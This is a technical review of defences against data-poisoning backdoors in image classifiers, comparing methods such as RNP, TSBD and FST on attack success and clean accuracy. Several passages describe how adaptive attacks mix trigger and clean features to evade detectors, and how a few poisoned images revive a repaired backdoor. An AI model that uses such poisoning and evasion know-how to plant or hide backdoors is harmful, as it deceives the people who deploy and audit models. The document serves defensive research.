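The main text reports an AUROC of 87.0% against this attack on a BadNets model. That figure averages eight settings, and an attacker would choose the strongest one. In that setting, the new trigger had an ASR of 94.5% and the detector's AUROC was 57.2%, close to guessing. On a Blend model, the average AUROC was only 57.6%, which is reported only in the appendix. The strongest setting for this model had an ASR of 96.7% and an AUROC of 36.4%, so triggered inputs tended to look *less* suspicious than clean ones.

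To achieve this, the attacker has to use a more visible trigger. In both of the strongest settings, the mask's entries added up to about 60, which is equivalent to replacing 60 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The usual BadNets patch replaces nine. The greater visibility could matter if a person looks at the inputs, but not if a system processes them automatically.

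## How is the exposed backdoor removed, and what does it cost?

An exposed model is too damaged to use, so the defender has to repair the original model based on what the exposed one reveals. To guide this repair, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) restores the lost accuracy under tight restrictions and identifies the filters that hinder the recovery.

### Recovering accuracy with one number per filter

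Li and colleagues (2023) freeze the unlearned weights $\hat\theta$ and give every filter a mask value that scales its output. All values start at 1. Gradient descent then lowers the loss on the same clean images that were used for unlearning, but it can change only the mask:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;m\odot\hat\theta),y).$$

Recovery takes 20 passes with a step size of 0.2, and mask values are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. It adjusts a few thousand numbers, whereas unlearning could change millions. Li and colleagues then return to the original backdoored model and delete every filter whose mask value ended below a threshold. They leave all other weights unchanged and do no fine-tuning afterwards.

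The earlier toy model shows how the mask can find a backdoor. It had a clean weight of 4 and a trigger weight of 6, and clean images activated the trigger feature at a strength of 0.3. Suppose unlearning stops when the clean weight has fallen to 1. The trigger weight has then risen to 6.9, so the margin on a clean image is $1-2.07=-1.07$ and the model misclassifies it. The mask's values can't exceed 1, so it can't raise the clean weight and can correct the error only by turning the trigger feature down. With that feature at zero, the margin is 1 and the model classifies the image correctly again. If the defender now deletes the trigger feature from the *original* model, both clean and triggered images have a margin of 4.

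In the toy model, RNP needs a little overlap between clean and backdoor features. If clean images don't activate the trigger feature at all, the gradient for its mask value is zero, so the value stays at 1 and RNP misses the backdoor.

Li and colleagues explain the mask differently. They argue that if recovery could change every weight, it would reverse the unlearning and reveal nothing about the backdoor. In their account, allowing only one number per filter forces the network to reuse dormant backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features, and these neurons end up with low mask values. The first claim is convincing, but the second is hard to reconcile with the method, because frozen weights can't take on a new task, and a filter that helps restore accuracy should keep a high mask value.

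They tested whether recovery needs to be coarser than unlearning on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, trying all four combinations of weight-level and filter-level steps. When both steps worked on weights, or both on filters, the backdoor features hardly changed. Unlearning filters and recovering weights removed them only from the deep layers. Only the combination RNP uses, unlearning weights and recovering filters, erased the backdoor features, and the attack success rates (ASR) and clean accuracies (CA) were consistent with this. This is good evidence for the design, though it comes from only one attack.

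The mask also works best when it covers the whole network. Masking only the first of the four residual blocks gave an ASR of 9.98% and a CA of 73.37%. Masking only the last block gave an ASR of 6.50% and a CA of 93.61%, slightly above the original 93.40%. Masking all four blocks gave an ASR of 0.20% and a CA of 92.22%.

### Where to set the threshold

The table shows how pruning proceeds on the same kind of model as the threshold rises.

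| Threshold | Filters pruned | ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 0.50 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.60 | 11 | 95.50% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 0.70 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.80 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

Pruning 23 filters leaves most of the backdoor working, and pruning another 18 almost eliminates it. Several filters seem to carry the trigger's signal, and enough of them must be pruned before the prediction changes. Increasing the number of pruned filters from 41 to 178 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and removes only the last 0.2 points of attack success rate.

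Li and colleagues say the mask values of backdoor filters fall almost to zero. In this run, no filter ended below 0.2, and 30 of the 41 that mattered were between 0.6 and 0.7. No obvious gap separated the backdoor filters from the rest, so the exact threshold matters a great deal. They recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.7, but in the table only the very top of that range works.

A defender can't see the ASR column, so the practical rule is to keep pruning until CA has dropped by about two points. Here that would lead to 0.70, the best setting. But a defender who accepts a loss of only one point, and can choose only from the settings in the table, would stop at 0.65, because 0.70 lowers CA by 1.18 points. At 0.65, the trigger would still work on 81% of images. CA differs by 0.58 points between the two settings, or about three images out of 500, so a defender who measures accuracy only on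 the defence data could easily choose the wrong one.

### RNP's main results

Wu and Wang's Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) is the obvious comparison, since it also learns a mask, but under adversarial weight perturbation instead of after unlearning. The table shows Li and colleagues' average results with 500 clean images, over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and five on a 12-class subset of ImageNet.

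| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-10 | CA, CIFAR-10 | ASR, ImageNet subset | CA, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.34% | 93.54% | 93.89% | 88.98% |
| Fine-pruning | 56.45% | 85.75% | 91.17% | 81.48% |
| I-BAU | 21.77% | 88.07% | 22.41% | 82.49% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 13.65% | 88.10% | 20.55% | 82.72% |
| ANP | 14.25% | 90.64% | 18.43% | 72.91% |
| RNP | 5.03% | 92.18% | 8.87% | 85.91% |

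(The twelve CA values listed for RNP on CIFAR-10 average 92.40%, slightly more than the printed 92.18%.)

RNP had a lower ASR than ANP for nine of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. The exceptions were Trojan, Dynamic and an attack that perturbs the weights. Much of the difference in average ASR comes from the feature collision attack, where ANP left an ASR of 74.75% and RNP left 1.80%. Li and colleagues suspect that ANP fails on this attack because the attack makes backdoor features collide with clean ones. Without feature collision, the averages are 8.7% for ANP and 5.3% for RNP. RNP also deleted fewer filters, an average of 76 compared with 110 for ANP.

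More clean data can make RNP worse. When Li and colleagues increased the defence data from 1% to 10% of the training set, ASR fell further for most attacks, but clean accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to less than 30% for Dynamic and CL. They suggest that these triggers cover the whole image and may be confused with clean features, so more unlearning leads RNP to prune clean neurons. More data also means more gradient steps per pass, which could have the same effect.

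Unlearning can also make fine-pruning, a much simpler method, more effective. Across ten of these attacks, fine-pruning left an average ASR of 50.4% when it started from the original models and 4.0% when it started from the unlearned ones. Average CA was also higher, at 91.2% compared with 86.4%. It isn't clear how the method was adapted for unlearned models, since the paper's stopping rule was to prune until CA falls below 80%, and an unlearned model starts far below that.

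### Other repairs that start from an exposed model

Expose Before You Defend (EBYD) turns the recovery and pruning steps of RNP into a separate removal method called Recover-Pruning. It learns a mask on the exposed model with the same step size, number of passes and recommended thresholds as RNP, then applies the mask to the original weights. Unlike in RNP, any exposure technique can come before these steps. Li and colleagues (2024) also applied exposure before plain fine-tuning, ANP and Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). The table shows averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with and without clean unlearning (CUL). The undefended models had an average ASR of 98.94% and a CA of 91.87%.

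| Removal method | ASR without CUL | ASR with CUL | CA without CUL | CA with CUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.29% | 6.88% | 92.20% | 89.69% |
| ANP | 9.61% | 2.73% | 91.92% | 90.91% |
| ABL | 37.57% | 10.68% | 86.04% | 90.81% |
| Recover-Pruning | 7.53% | 1.37% | 91.04% | 91.40% |

Exposure reduced the average ASR for every method, but it also lowered CA by 2.5 points with fine-tuning and by one point with ANP. Fine-tuning is the simplest test of what exposure adds, because only the starting weights differ. It is also the method where the exposed weights end up in the deployed model, so any clean feature that fine-tuning doesn't restore stays lost. For the Adv attack, CA after fine-tuning was only 81.88%.

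ABL's average with CUL includes one failure, Adv, whose ASR was still 94.57%. The other nine attacks averaged 1.4%. When the same model was exposed with weight perturbation instead, ABL reduced Adv's ASR to 0.88%, and with confusion fine-tuning it reduced it to 0.99%. ABL was designed to be used during training, but the paper's appendix describes applying its unlearning step to triggers that Neural Cleanse has recovered. If these results come from that procedure, a badly recovered trigger would explain the failure, because the defender would have unlearned the wrong pattern. Recover-Pruning doesn't need a trigger, and with CUL it lowered Adv's ASR to 0.58%.

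CUL isn't always the best exposure technique to pair with a removal method. Weight perturbation before ABL gave an average attack success rate of 2.23%, compared with 10.68% for CUL. The choice matters little before Recover-Pruning, where the four exposure techniques gave averages between 1.37% and 3.14%.

The paper reports some of these results inconsistently. Another table, apparently for the same experiments, lists an average ASR of 1.65% for Recover-Pruning with CUL and 13.63% for ANP, which would make ANP four points worse than in the table above. A difference of a point or two between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

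On a 20-class ImageNet subset, Li and colleagues (2024) report that Recover-Pruning lowered the average ASR across five attacks from 91.89% to 10.08% and CA from 78.98% to 75.09%. But the clean accuracies of the five undefended models are each exactly 10.00 points lower than those in the 2023 paper (78.53% versus 88.53% for BadNets, for example). The two papers used different numbers of classes and different networks, and one of the five attacks is different, so separate measurements would be unlikely to produce the same gap every time. The 2024 paper doesn't explain the gap, and someone should check that table before relying on it.

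### Does recovery need unlearning at all?

The two papers report conflicting results for learning the mask on the original model. In 2023, Li and colleagues concluded that unlearning is indispensable because, without it, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% for all five attacks they tried. In the 2024 paper, Recover-Pruning reached an ASR of 7.53% without first exposing the backdoor. Four attacks appear in both experiments.

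| Attack | ASR, 2023 | CA lost, 2023 | ASR, 2024 | CA lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.01 points | 30.70% | 0.82 points |
| SIG | 90.61% | 0.02 points | 1.90% | 0.36 points |
| CL (Adv) | 100% | 1.00 points | 7.56% | 4.79 points |
| Dynamic | 99.85% | 0.10 points | 16.22% | 0.85 points |

One possible explanation is the size of the units that the mask controls. The 2023 mask has one value per filter, while the 2024 paper describes a mask over all neurons with the same dimension as the model's parameters. Taken literally, this would mean one value per weight. But "neuron" probably means a whole channel here, because the 2023 paper warns against finer masks and the 2024 algorithm writes the mask in the same way as the earlier one. The 2024 experiments on the language model BERT also use a coarse mask, applied only to the normalisation layers.

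A simpler reason is that the pruning probably went further in 2024 than in 2023. In the CA columns, accuracy barely changed in 2023 for three of the four attacks, as if almost nothing had been pruned, while every model lost more accuracy in 2024.

The toy model shows how both results could come from the same mask. On the original model, a clean image has a margin of 2.2, and the gradient pulling down the trigger feature's mask value is 0.18. Partial unlearning raises that gradient to 1.54, almost nine times as large. Without unlearning, the mask value still falls, but slowly, and may end at 0.95 instead of 0.6, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 would prune nothing. A defender who prunes the lowest values first until accuracy drops would still remove the backdoor, as long as the values are in the right order.

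This is a conjecture, and other differences may matter. For example, the 2024 experiments changed the labels of poisoned images for all attacks, even the clean-label attacks SIG and CL. Pruning the same number of filters from the same models, with and without unlearning, would settle most of the question, and code for both papers is available. If the conjecture is right, the 2023 ablation shows only that unlearning spreads the mask values further apart. Exposure would then improve Recover-Pruning by an amount closer to the 2024 figure, an average of 6.2 points of ASR, about half of which comes from BadNets alone.

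### Resetting the weights that moved

Clean unlearning can also identify suspicious weights without a recovery step. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), which measures how far each weight moves during unlearning.

They unlearn clean images until CA falls to 10% or less, with a step size of 0.0001. For neuron $k$, they add up the changes in all its weights:

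$$\text{NWC}_k=\sum_i\big|\theta^{\,ki}_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta^{\,ki}_{\text{original}}\big|.$$

A neuron here is again a whole filter. The method selects the 15% of neurons with the largest totals, ranks the weights inside them by how much each one changed, and sets the top 70% of these weights to zero in the original model. If all neurons had equally many weights, this would erase about a tenth of the network. The share may be larger, because the score is a sum and so tends to be higher for neurons with many weights, which are in the deeper layers. RNP, by comparison, deleted less than 1% of the filters to remove BadNets.

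Zeroing weights on this scale removes the backdoor but damages the clean function, so TSBD needs a second stage to repair it. Ordinary fine-tuning brings back some of the backdoor. Lin and colleagues had also found that neurons in backdoored models have larger gradients than those in clean models, and so they penalise large gradients while fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|.$$

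Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for millions of weights. Instead, they compute the gradient at the current weights, take a trial step of length $r$ in the direction that raises the loss, and compute the gradient again there. The actual update uses a mixture:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\!\left(\theta+r\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|}\right),\qquad \alpha=\lambda/r.$$

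With their settings of $r=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.7$, 30% of the update comes from the current position and 70% from the trial position. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one.

The next table shows the stages separately for four attacks on CIFAR-10. LF adds a smooth, low-frequency pattern, and SSBA uses a different invisible trigger for each image. Each cell gives ASR, then CA.

| Attack | After zeroing weights | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
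|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0% / 80.94% | 1.69% / 90.66% | 1.37% / 90.72% |
| Blend | 0% / 82.72% | 6.39% / 91.40% | 2.61% / 91.61% |
| LF | 0% / 82.42% | 5.57% / 91.51% | 2.64% / 91.20% |
| SSBA | 0% / 83.10% | 7.60% / 91.12% | 1.66% / 91.57% |

Zeroing the weights provides most of the protection. The penalty lowers the average ASR by about another three points and has little effect on CA. Choosing individual weights within the selected neurons helps preserve CA. When Lin and colleagues zeroed whole neurons until the ASR was almost zero, CA before fine-tuning averaged 74.2%, compared with 82.3% for their method.

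Over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, TSBD reduced the average attack success rate from 97.29% to 2.18% and raised average clean accuracy from 91.34% to 91.70%. The rise in clean accuracy comes entirely from the SIG, Input-aware and WaNet models; on the other five, clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points. At least for WaNet, the rise is probably because the BackdoorBench model was under-trained.

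| Dataset | Attacks | ASR before | ASR after TSBD | CA before | CA after TSBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.29% | 2.18% | 91.34% | 91.70% |
| German traffic signs | 7 | 92.19% | 0.93% | 97.90% | 97.43% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 7 | 99.19% | 1.01% | 56.22% | 53.83% |

These results use 5% of the training data as defence data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. With RNP's usual 500 images, the average ASR was 2.87% and CA was 89.63%. With 250 images, the ASR was still 2.93%, but CA fell to 86.42%. The second stage needs the data because it has to repair a lot of damage.

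### Which neurons does clean unlearning change most?

RNP and TSBD both start with clean unlearning but are based on opposite accounts of its effects. Li and colleagues (2023), who proposed RNP, hold that unlearning mainly changes clean neurons and that, without a recovery step, one should remove the neurons that changed *least*. In TSBD, Lin and colleagues remove the neurons that changed most.

The evidence for the first view is an ablation in which Li and colleagues pruned the unlearned model directly. The attack success rate fell to 0.44% or less for four attacks and to 7.52% for feature collision, but clean accuracy was between 11.8% and 40.5%. They conclude that the pruning removed some clean neurons along with the backdoor neurons. However, the pruned model kept its unlearned weights, so its accuracy would have been low whichever neurons they removed.

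Lin and colleagues compared clean unlearning with unlearning on triggered images, which should alter backdoor neurons. For four attacks, the neurons that changed most in one procedure also tended to change most in the other. This correlation may not be due to the backdoor, because a neuron that strongly influences the output will probably change a lot during unlearning on any images. Comparing unlearning on two unrelated sets of clean images would show how much correlation to expect without a trigger.

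Their better evidence comes from measuring how much each neuron's activation changes when the trigger is added to an image. They took the neurons with the largest changes as the true backdoor neurons. The ranking by weight change matched this list better than the rankings from fine-pruning, ANP and RNP, for every share of neurons they tried. Fine-pruning also worked better against most attacks when it used the weight-change ranking. So, at least in these models, the weights that change most include many that the backdoor uses.

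Both accounts could be correct for different backdoors. The gradient for one incoming weight of a neuron is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ki}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a_k}\,\sigma'(z_k)\,h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the input that the weight multiplies, $z_k$ the neuron's weighted sum, $\sigma$ the ReLU function, and $a_k=\sigma(z_k)$ its output. In a fully connected layer, all neurons receive the same inputs. They differ in how strongly their output affects the loss and in whether they are active, since $\sigma'$ is zero for a dormant neuron.

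As an invented example, suppose a backdoor neuron affects the loss six times as strongly as a typical clean neuron that is always active. If clean images never activate the backdoor neuron, it doesn't move at all, as the 2023 account requires. If half of them activate it, it moves about three times as far as the clean neuron, and if one in six does, the two move about equally far. A backdoor neuron can therefore be among those that move most without responding often to clean images.

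The activations that Lin and colleagues recorded fit the second case. In the last convolutional layer, the neurons whose weights changed most tended to respond more strongly to both triggered and clean images. During clean unlearning, responses to triggered images rose while responses to clean images changed only slightly. Lin and colleagues infer that the network still has the clean evidence, and that accuracy falls because the backdoor neurons outweigh it. In the feature maps of Li and colleagues (2023), by contrast, the clean response weakened while the response to the trigger remained largely intact.

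However, they looked at an early part of the network and a single image, and their unlearning used a step size a hundred times larger. To find out whether the disagreement is real, someone would have to apply both measurements to the same models at several depths.

### Results from a rival group

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that new defences are often tested against too few earlier methods, on too few models and datasets. Their benchmark puts 20 attacks and 32 defences, including RNP, into one codebase, and they ran 11,492 combinations of attack and defence. Lin and colleagues used the benchmark's default configurations to compare their own defence, TSBD, with RNP and ANP. They had an interest in the outcome, but their results are still a useful check on the figures from RNP's inventors.

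Six attacks appear in both sets of experiments on CIFAR-10. Dynamic and Input-aware are two names for the same one.

| Attack | RNP's ASR (Li and colleagues, 2023) | RNP's ASR (Lin and colleagues) | ANP's ASR (Li and colleagues, 2023) | ANP's ASR (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.20% | 24.97% | 0.53% | 5.91% |
| Blend | 0.33% | 79.74% | 0.50% | 84.90% |
| SIG | 0.43% | 98.27% | 1.19% | 36.43% |
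| Trojan | 2.23% | 3.59% | 1.00% | 46.27% |
| WaNet | 10.98% | 0.96% | 13.14% | 2.22% |
| Dynamic (Input-aware) | 15.24% | 1.84% | 9.20% | 1.32% |

Both methods did much worse against Blend and SIG than in the 2023 paper, and better against WaNet and Dynamic. Over all eight attacks that Lin and colleagues tried, RNP left an average ASR of 29.28% and a CA of 88.99%. Plain fine-tuning, the simplest possible defence, left an ASR of 34.75% and a CA of 92.13%. RNP therefore reduced ASR by only about 5.5 points more than fine-tuning did, and its CA was about three points lower.

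The differences were even larger on other datasets and networks. On German traffic signs, Li and colleagues had reduced the ASR to 1.64% for Blend and 6.96% for Trojan, but it remained at 99.64% and 100% in the tests by Lin and colleagues. On Tiny ImageNet, RNP reduced the average ASR to 0.02%, but CA fell from 56.22% to 32.24%. On a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, RNP left an average ASR of 33.63% and reduced CA from 88.09% to 61.64%.

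Lin and colleagues also report a combined score, by which RNP ranks second of nine methods on Tiny ImageNet. The score gives equal weight to a point of ASR removed and a point of CA lost, so a defence that removes almost half of a model's accuracy can still score well.

RNP's settings may explain why it pruned too little in some cases and too much in others. For SIG on CIFAR-10, it probably pruned nothing, because ASR and CA were exactly the same before and after. Li and colleagues used 5 to 15 passes of unlearning, depending on the dataset, network and attack, and chose the pruning threshold for each model. Lin and colleagues mostly kept the benchmark's defaults, but they reduced RNP's clean data to 0.5% of the training set, or 250 images for CIFAR-10, because RNP failed to defend well with the 5% that the other methods received.

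Someone who tunes RNP well may therefore get the better results, but a defender doesn't know which attack to tune it for and has no triggered images to check the result with.

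## When do clean and backdoor features fail to separate?

Backdoor exposure assumes that the clean and backdoor functions have little overlap. Li and colleagues (2023) say that their removal method, RNP, has trouble with low poisoning rates and lightweight networks, and that a stronger attack might defeat it. Later studies found that even after a repair has reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero, a few poisoned images can restore the backdoor.

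### Few poisoned images

The table shows how RNP performed when Li and colleagues (2023) lowered the poisoning rate for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy (CA). The defender always had 500 clean images.

| Poisoned images | No defence | ANP | RNP | RNP, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 100% / 93.40% | 0.53% / 91.61% | 0.20% / 92.22% | 3.78% / 92.64% |
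| 2,500 (5%) | 100% / 92.59% | 1.63% / 78.83% | 0.32% / 90.26% | 2.51% / 90.18% |
| 500 (1%) | 99.96% / 92.67% | 75.80% / 59.42% | 5.29% / 84.80% | 4.45% / 86.59% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 99.18% / 92.36% | 0% / 14.42% | 0% / 56.32% | 0.46% / 77.29% |

(The paper prints the last rate as 0.05%, but 250 of 50,000 images is 0.5%.)

RNP still removes the backdoor at 0.5%, but clean accuracy falls by 36 points, and fine-tuning restores only 21 of them. A real defender would probably get a different result. RNP usually stops pruning once accuracy has dropped by about two points, so in the last two rows it would have stopped much earlier and presumably left more of the backdoor in place.

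Li and colleagues suspect that a low poisoning rate hides the backdoor neurons among the clean ones. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion by testing simpler repairs. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing, which retrains only the last layer. At poisoning rates of 10% or more, linear probing reduced the ASR to below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At 1% and 0.5%, it did not reduce the ASR, which averaged 89.9% over four attacks without a defence, 90.9% after linear probing and 74.4% after fine-tuning the whole network.

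Their direct evidence for mixed features is a pair of t-SNE maps for the Blend attack. Triggered images form a separate cluster at a poisoning rate of 10% and overlap with the target class at 1%. Such maps can mislead, but another of their experiments gives better evidence. They replaced the last layer's weights with random ones and fine-tuned the whole network on clean images. The new layer was never trained on triggered images, so it should give them the target label only if their features resemble those of the target class. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it gave that label to 79.3% of triggered images for BadNets and 49.8% for Blend. This fits Yu's finding that a trigger moves features in nearly the same direction as genuine evidence for the target class.

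However, this overlap does not grow steadily as the poisoning rate falls. For Blend, the same test gave 60.9% at a 5% poisoning rate, more than at 0.5%.

Clean and backdoor features can also separate when few images are poisoned. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, poisoned only 150 CIFAR-10 images, about 0.3% of the training set, and tried six ordinary attacks. In all six, the poisoned images and the genuine images of the target class had clearly different features. SPECTRE, a detector that searches the training data for such differences, found at least 96% of the poisoned images. When Blend poisoned only 50 images, SPECTRE still found 84% of them.

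SPECTRE has an advantage over RNP because the data it searches contain the poisoned images. A defender using RNP with 500 clean images has to locate the backdoor using data that barely activate it. At low poisoning rates, RNP may therefore fail because the defender can no longer tell from clean images which filters to remove, even though the backdoor's effect on the features is still distinct.

### Moving the features away from the backdoor

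Min and colleagues (2023) propose Feature Shift Tuning (FST) for these cases. FST doesn't try to find the backdoor neurons. It gives the last layer random weights $w$, then fine-tunes the whole network on clean images while pushing $w$ away from the original last layer $w^{\text{ori}}$:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta,w),y\big)+\alpha\,\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle,\qquad \|w\|=\|w^{\text{ori}}\|.$$

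Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of all the other layers. The inner product $\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ is high when the two sets of weights point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. Because $w$ has a fixed length, training cannot lower the penalty just by making the weights larger.

The penalty's gradient is $\alpha w^{\text{ori}}$, which doesn't depend on the images, so it acts even on features that clean images never activate. It turns the target label's weights away from their old direction. The earlier layers then have to give genuine target-class images new features so that the model still classifies them correctly. Nothing in the clean data would make triggered images change in the same way, so their features probably stay closer to the old direction, which now lowers the target label's score.

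This explanation comes from the formula, but the results are consistent with it. After FST, models with a BadNets backdoor classified between 0.00% and 0.02% of triggered images as the target label. In a later study by the same group, a model that had never been poisoned classified 0.57% of triggered images that way.

Ten passes over 1,000 clean images with FST reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 87.81% to 0.52%, and CA fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. These averages cover seven attacks, mostly at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. For BadNets at 0.5%, where RNP lost so much accuracy, the ASR was 0.02% and CA was 93.63%. The highest remaining ASR was 3.07%, for Blend at 5%. On German traffic signs, the average ASR was 0.41%, and CA fell by 1.2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR was 0.19%, but CA fell from 85.22% to 79.67%.

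Part of FST's lead over RNP may come from differences in set-up. Both papers also tested ANP against BadNets at 0.5%. ANP left a CA of 14.42% in the RNP paper, but a CA of 84.81% and an ASR of 12.12% in the FST paper. Min and colleagues used twice as much clean data in the FST paper, and the models and other settings may also differ.

### Lightweight networks

Li and colleagues (2023) tested RNP on four network types with BadNets, Trojan and Blend at the usual poisoning rate. It worked well on ResNet-18, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, where CA fell by less than three points. On EfficientNet-B0, RNP reduced ASR to 1.18–4.38%, but CA dropped from about 76% to 64–68%. ANP did much worse, with a CA of 21–34%.

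Their explanation is that a lightweight network has few neurons to spare, so clean and backdoor features are harder to separate. That would match the older idea that a backdoor occupies spare capacity. But MobileNet-V2 is also lightweight, and RNP reduced its accuracy by at most 2.8 points.

Before any defence, the EfficientNet models also had a CA about 16 points lower than that of the other three networks. They may have been poorly trained for small images, and a poorly trained clean function could be easier to damage. Training EfficientNet to over 90% accuracy and running RNP again would test this explanation.

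Results depend on settings as well as architecture. On VGG-19, RNP lowered accuracy by at most 0.54 points in these tests, far less than the drop Lin and colleagues found.

### Backdoors without a single target label

Li and colleagues (2023) found that RNP removed most of the backdoor in all-to-all attacks with BadNets, Trojan and Blend, even though the backdoor function in these attacks depends on the clean function.

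| All-to-all attack | ASR before | ASR after RNP | CA before | CA after RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.18% | 1.24% | 92.65% | 92.56% |
| Trojan | 91.98% | 8.78% | 92.57% | 90.67% |
| Blend | 84.23% | 11.56% | 92.38% | 90.02% |

These results are evidence against any explanation that RNP works because the exposed model assigns every input to the target label. Every class is a target in these models, so there is no single target label to reveal. RNP also returns a suspected target label, and any answer would be misleading for these models, but the mask doesn't use that label.

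A possible explanation is that only the model's response to the trigger is separable. The network could recognise a plane with its ordinary features and use a few other filters to detect the trigger and shift the label. Removing those filters would stop the shift and leave the plane recognisable. Label consistency may therefore help a defender find the target of an ordinary backdoor, but it may not be necessary for removing the backdoor.

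### Attacks designed to mix the features

Qi and colleagues tested a common assumption, called latent separability, that poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters in a backdoored network's features. They reasoned that a model learns an ordinary trigger as a strong shortcut that has little to do with the rest of the image. Their two adaptive attacks encourage the model to rely on the trigger and the rest of the image together. The attacker controls only part of the training data and cannot influence the training itself.

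The silhouette scores in the table compare the features of poisoned and clean images in the target class, and a lower score means less separation.

| Attack | ASR | Silhouette score | Poisoned images found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 0.47 | 100% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 0.26 | 96.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 0.11 | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 0.09 | 0% |

Clean accuracy was almost the same for all four. Three other detectors that rely on clean and backdoor features forming separate clusters also failed against the adaptive attacks, so the features commonly separate in latent space, but not always.

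The attacks become much easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approaches 1,000, because the model then learns a strong response to the trigger. Even with 150 poisoned images, Qi and colleagues could see some difference between the poisoned and clean images when they knew which were which.

The first limit affects the evidence for RNP. Li and colleagues (2023) report that RNP reduced the ASR of Adaptive-Blend from 71.86% to 1.09%, while accuracy fell by 1.8 points. But they used a poisoning rate of 10% (5,000 images), far above the rate at which the attack loses much of its stealth. Their result therefore provides little evidence of how well RNP works against the attack as Qi and colleagues designed it.

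FST reduced the attack success rate of a harder version of Adaptive-Blend, with a poisoning rate of 0.3%, from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.43% to 0.68% on traffic signs. An attack can therefore defeat a search for clusters and still fail against a method that changes the features.

Li and colleagues also designed two attackers who try to make backdoor neurons hard to distinguish from clean ones. RNP left an ASR of 13.22% against the first and 18.09% against the second, compared with an average of 5.03% in its main tests. ANP left 24.81% against the first and 54.01% against the second. The second attacker had to accept a weaker backdoor, whose ASR was only 73.36% before any defence, and a CA of 88.56%.

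RNP weakens under attack but doesn't fail completely. However, its inventors designed both attacks, and outsiders with more reason to break the method might design stronger ones.

### Backdoors that come back

A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer changes the label, but the network may still have the features behind the backdoor. In the RNP results at a 10% poisoning rate, fine-tuning on clean images alone raised the ASR from 0.20% to 3.78%, which weakly suggests that some of those features remained.

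Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by seeing how quickly a repaired model relearns its backdoor. They fine-tuned each repaired model for five passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, of which one to ten carried the original trigger and the target label. They used so few poisoned images that a model without a backdoor would hardly learn the trigger. Using ten BadNets images instead of five would have substantially raised even a clean model's attack success rate.

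The table gives the average ASR over four attacks (BadNets, Blend, SSBA and LC) on a ResNet-18. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model toward weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. In exact purification, the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with their correct labels.

| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
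| Repaired with ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Repaired with I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Repaired with FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Repaired with BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |

FST had the lowest ASR of the repaired models before retuning and one of the highest afterwards. This makes sense if FST changes how the network uses the trigger's features without erasing them. As long as triggered images still share a distinct set of features, a few examples are enough to reconnect those features to the target label.

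The study didn't include RNP, but RNP probably has the same weakness. Like ANP, it deletes filters and leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and the backdoors that ANP removed came back.

Exact purification shows that the defender's lack of information is a large part of the problem. It lowered clean accuracy by only about one point, so for these four attacks the network could lose the backdoor and keep its ordinary function. However, exact purification also trains the model to give triggered images their correct labels. The purified model's resistance to retuning may partly come from having learned to ignore the trigger, and doesn't prove that every trace of the backdoor is gone.

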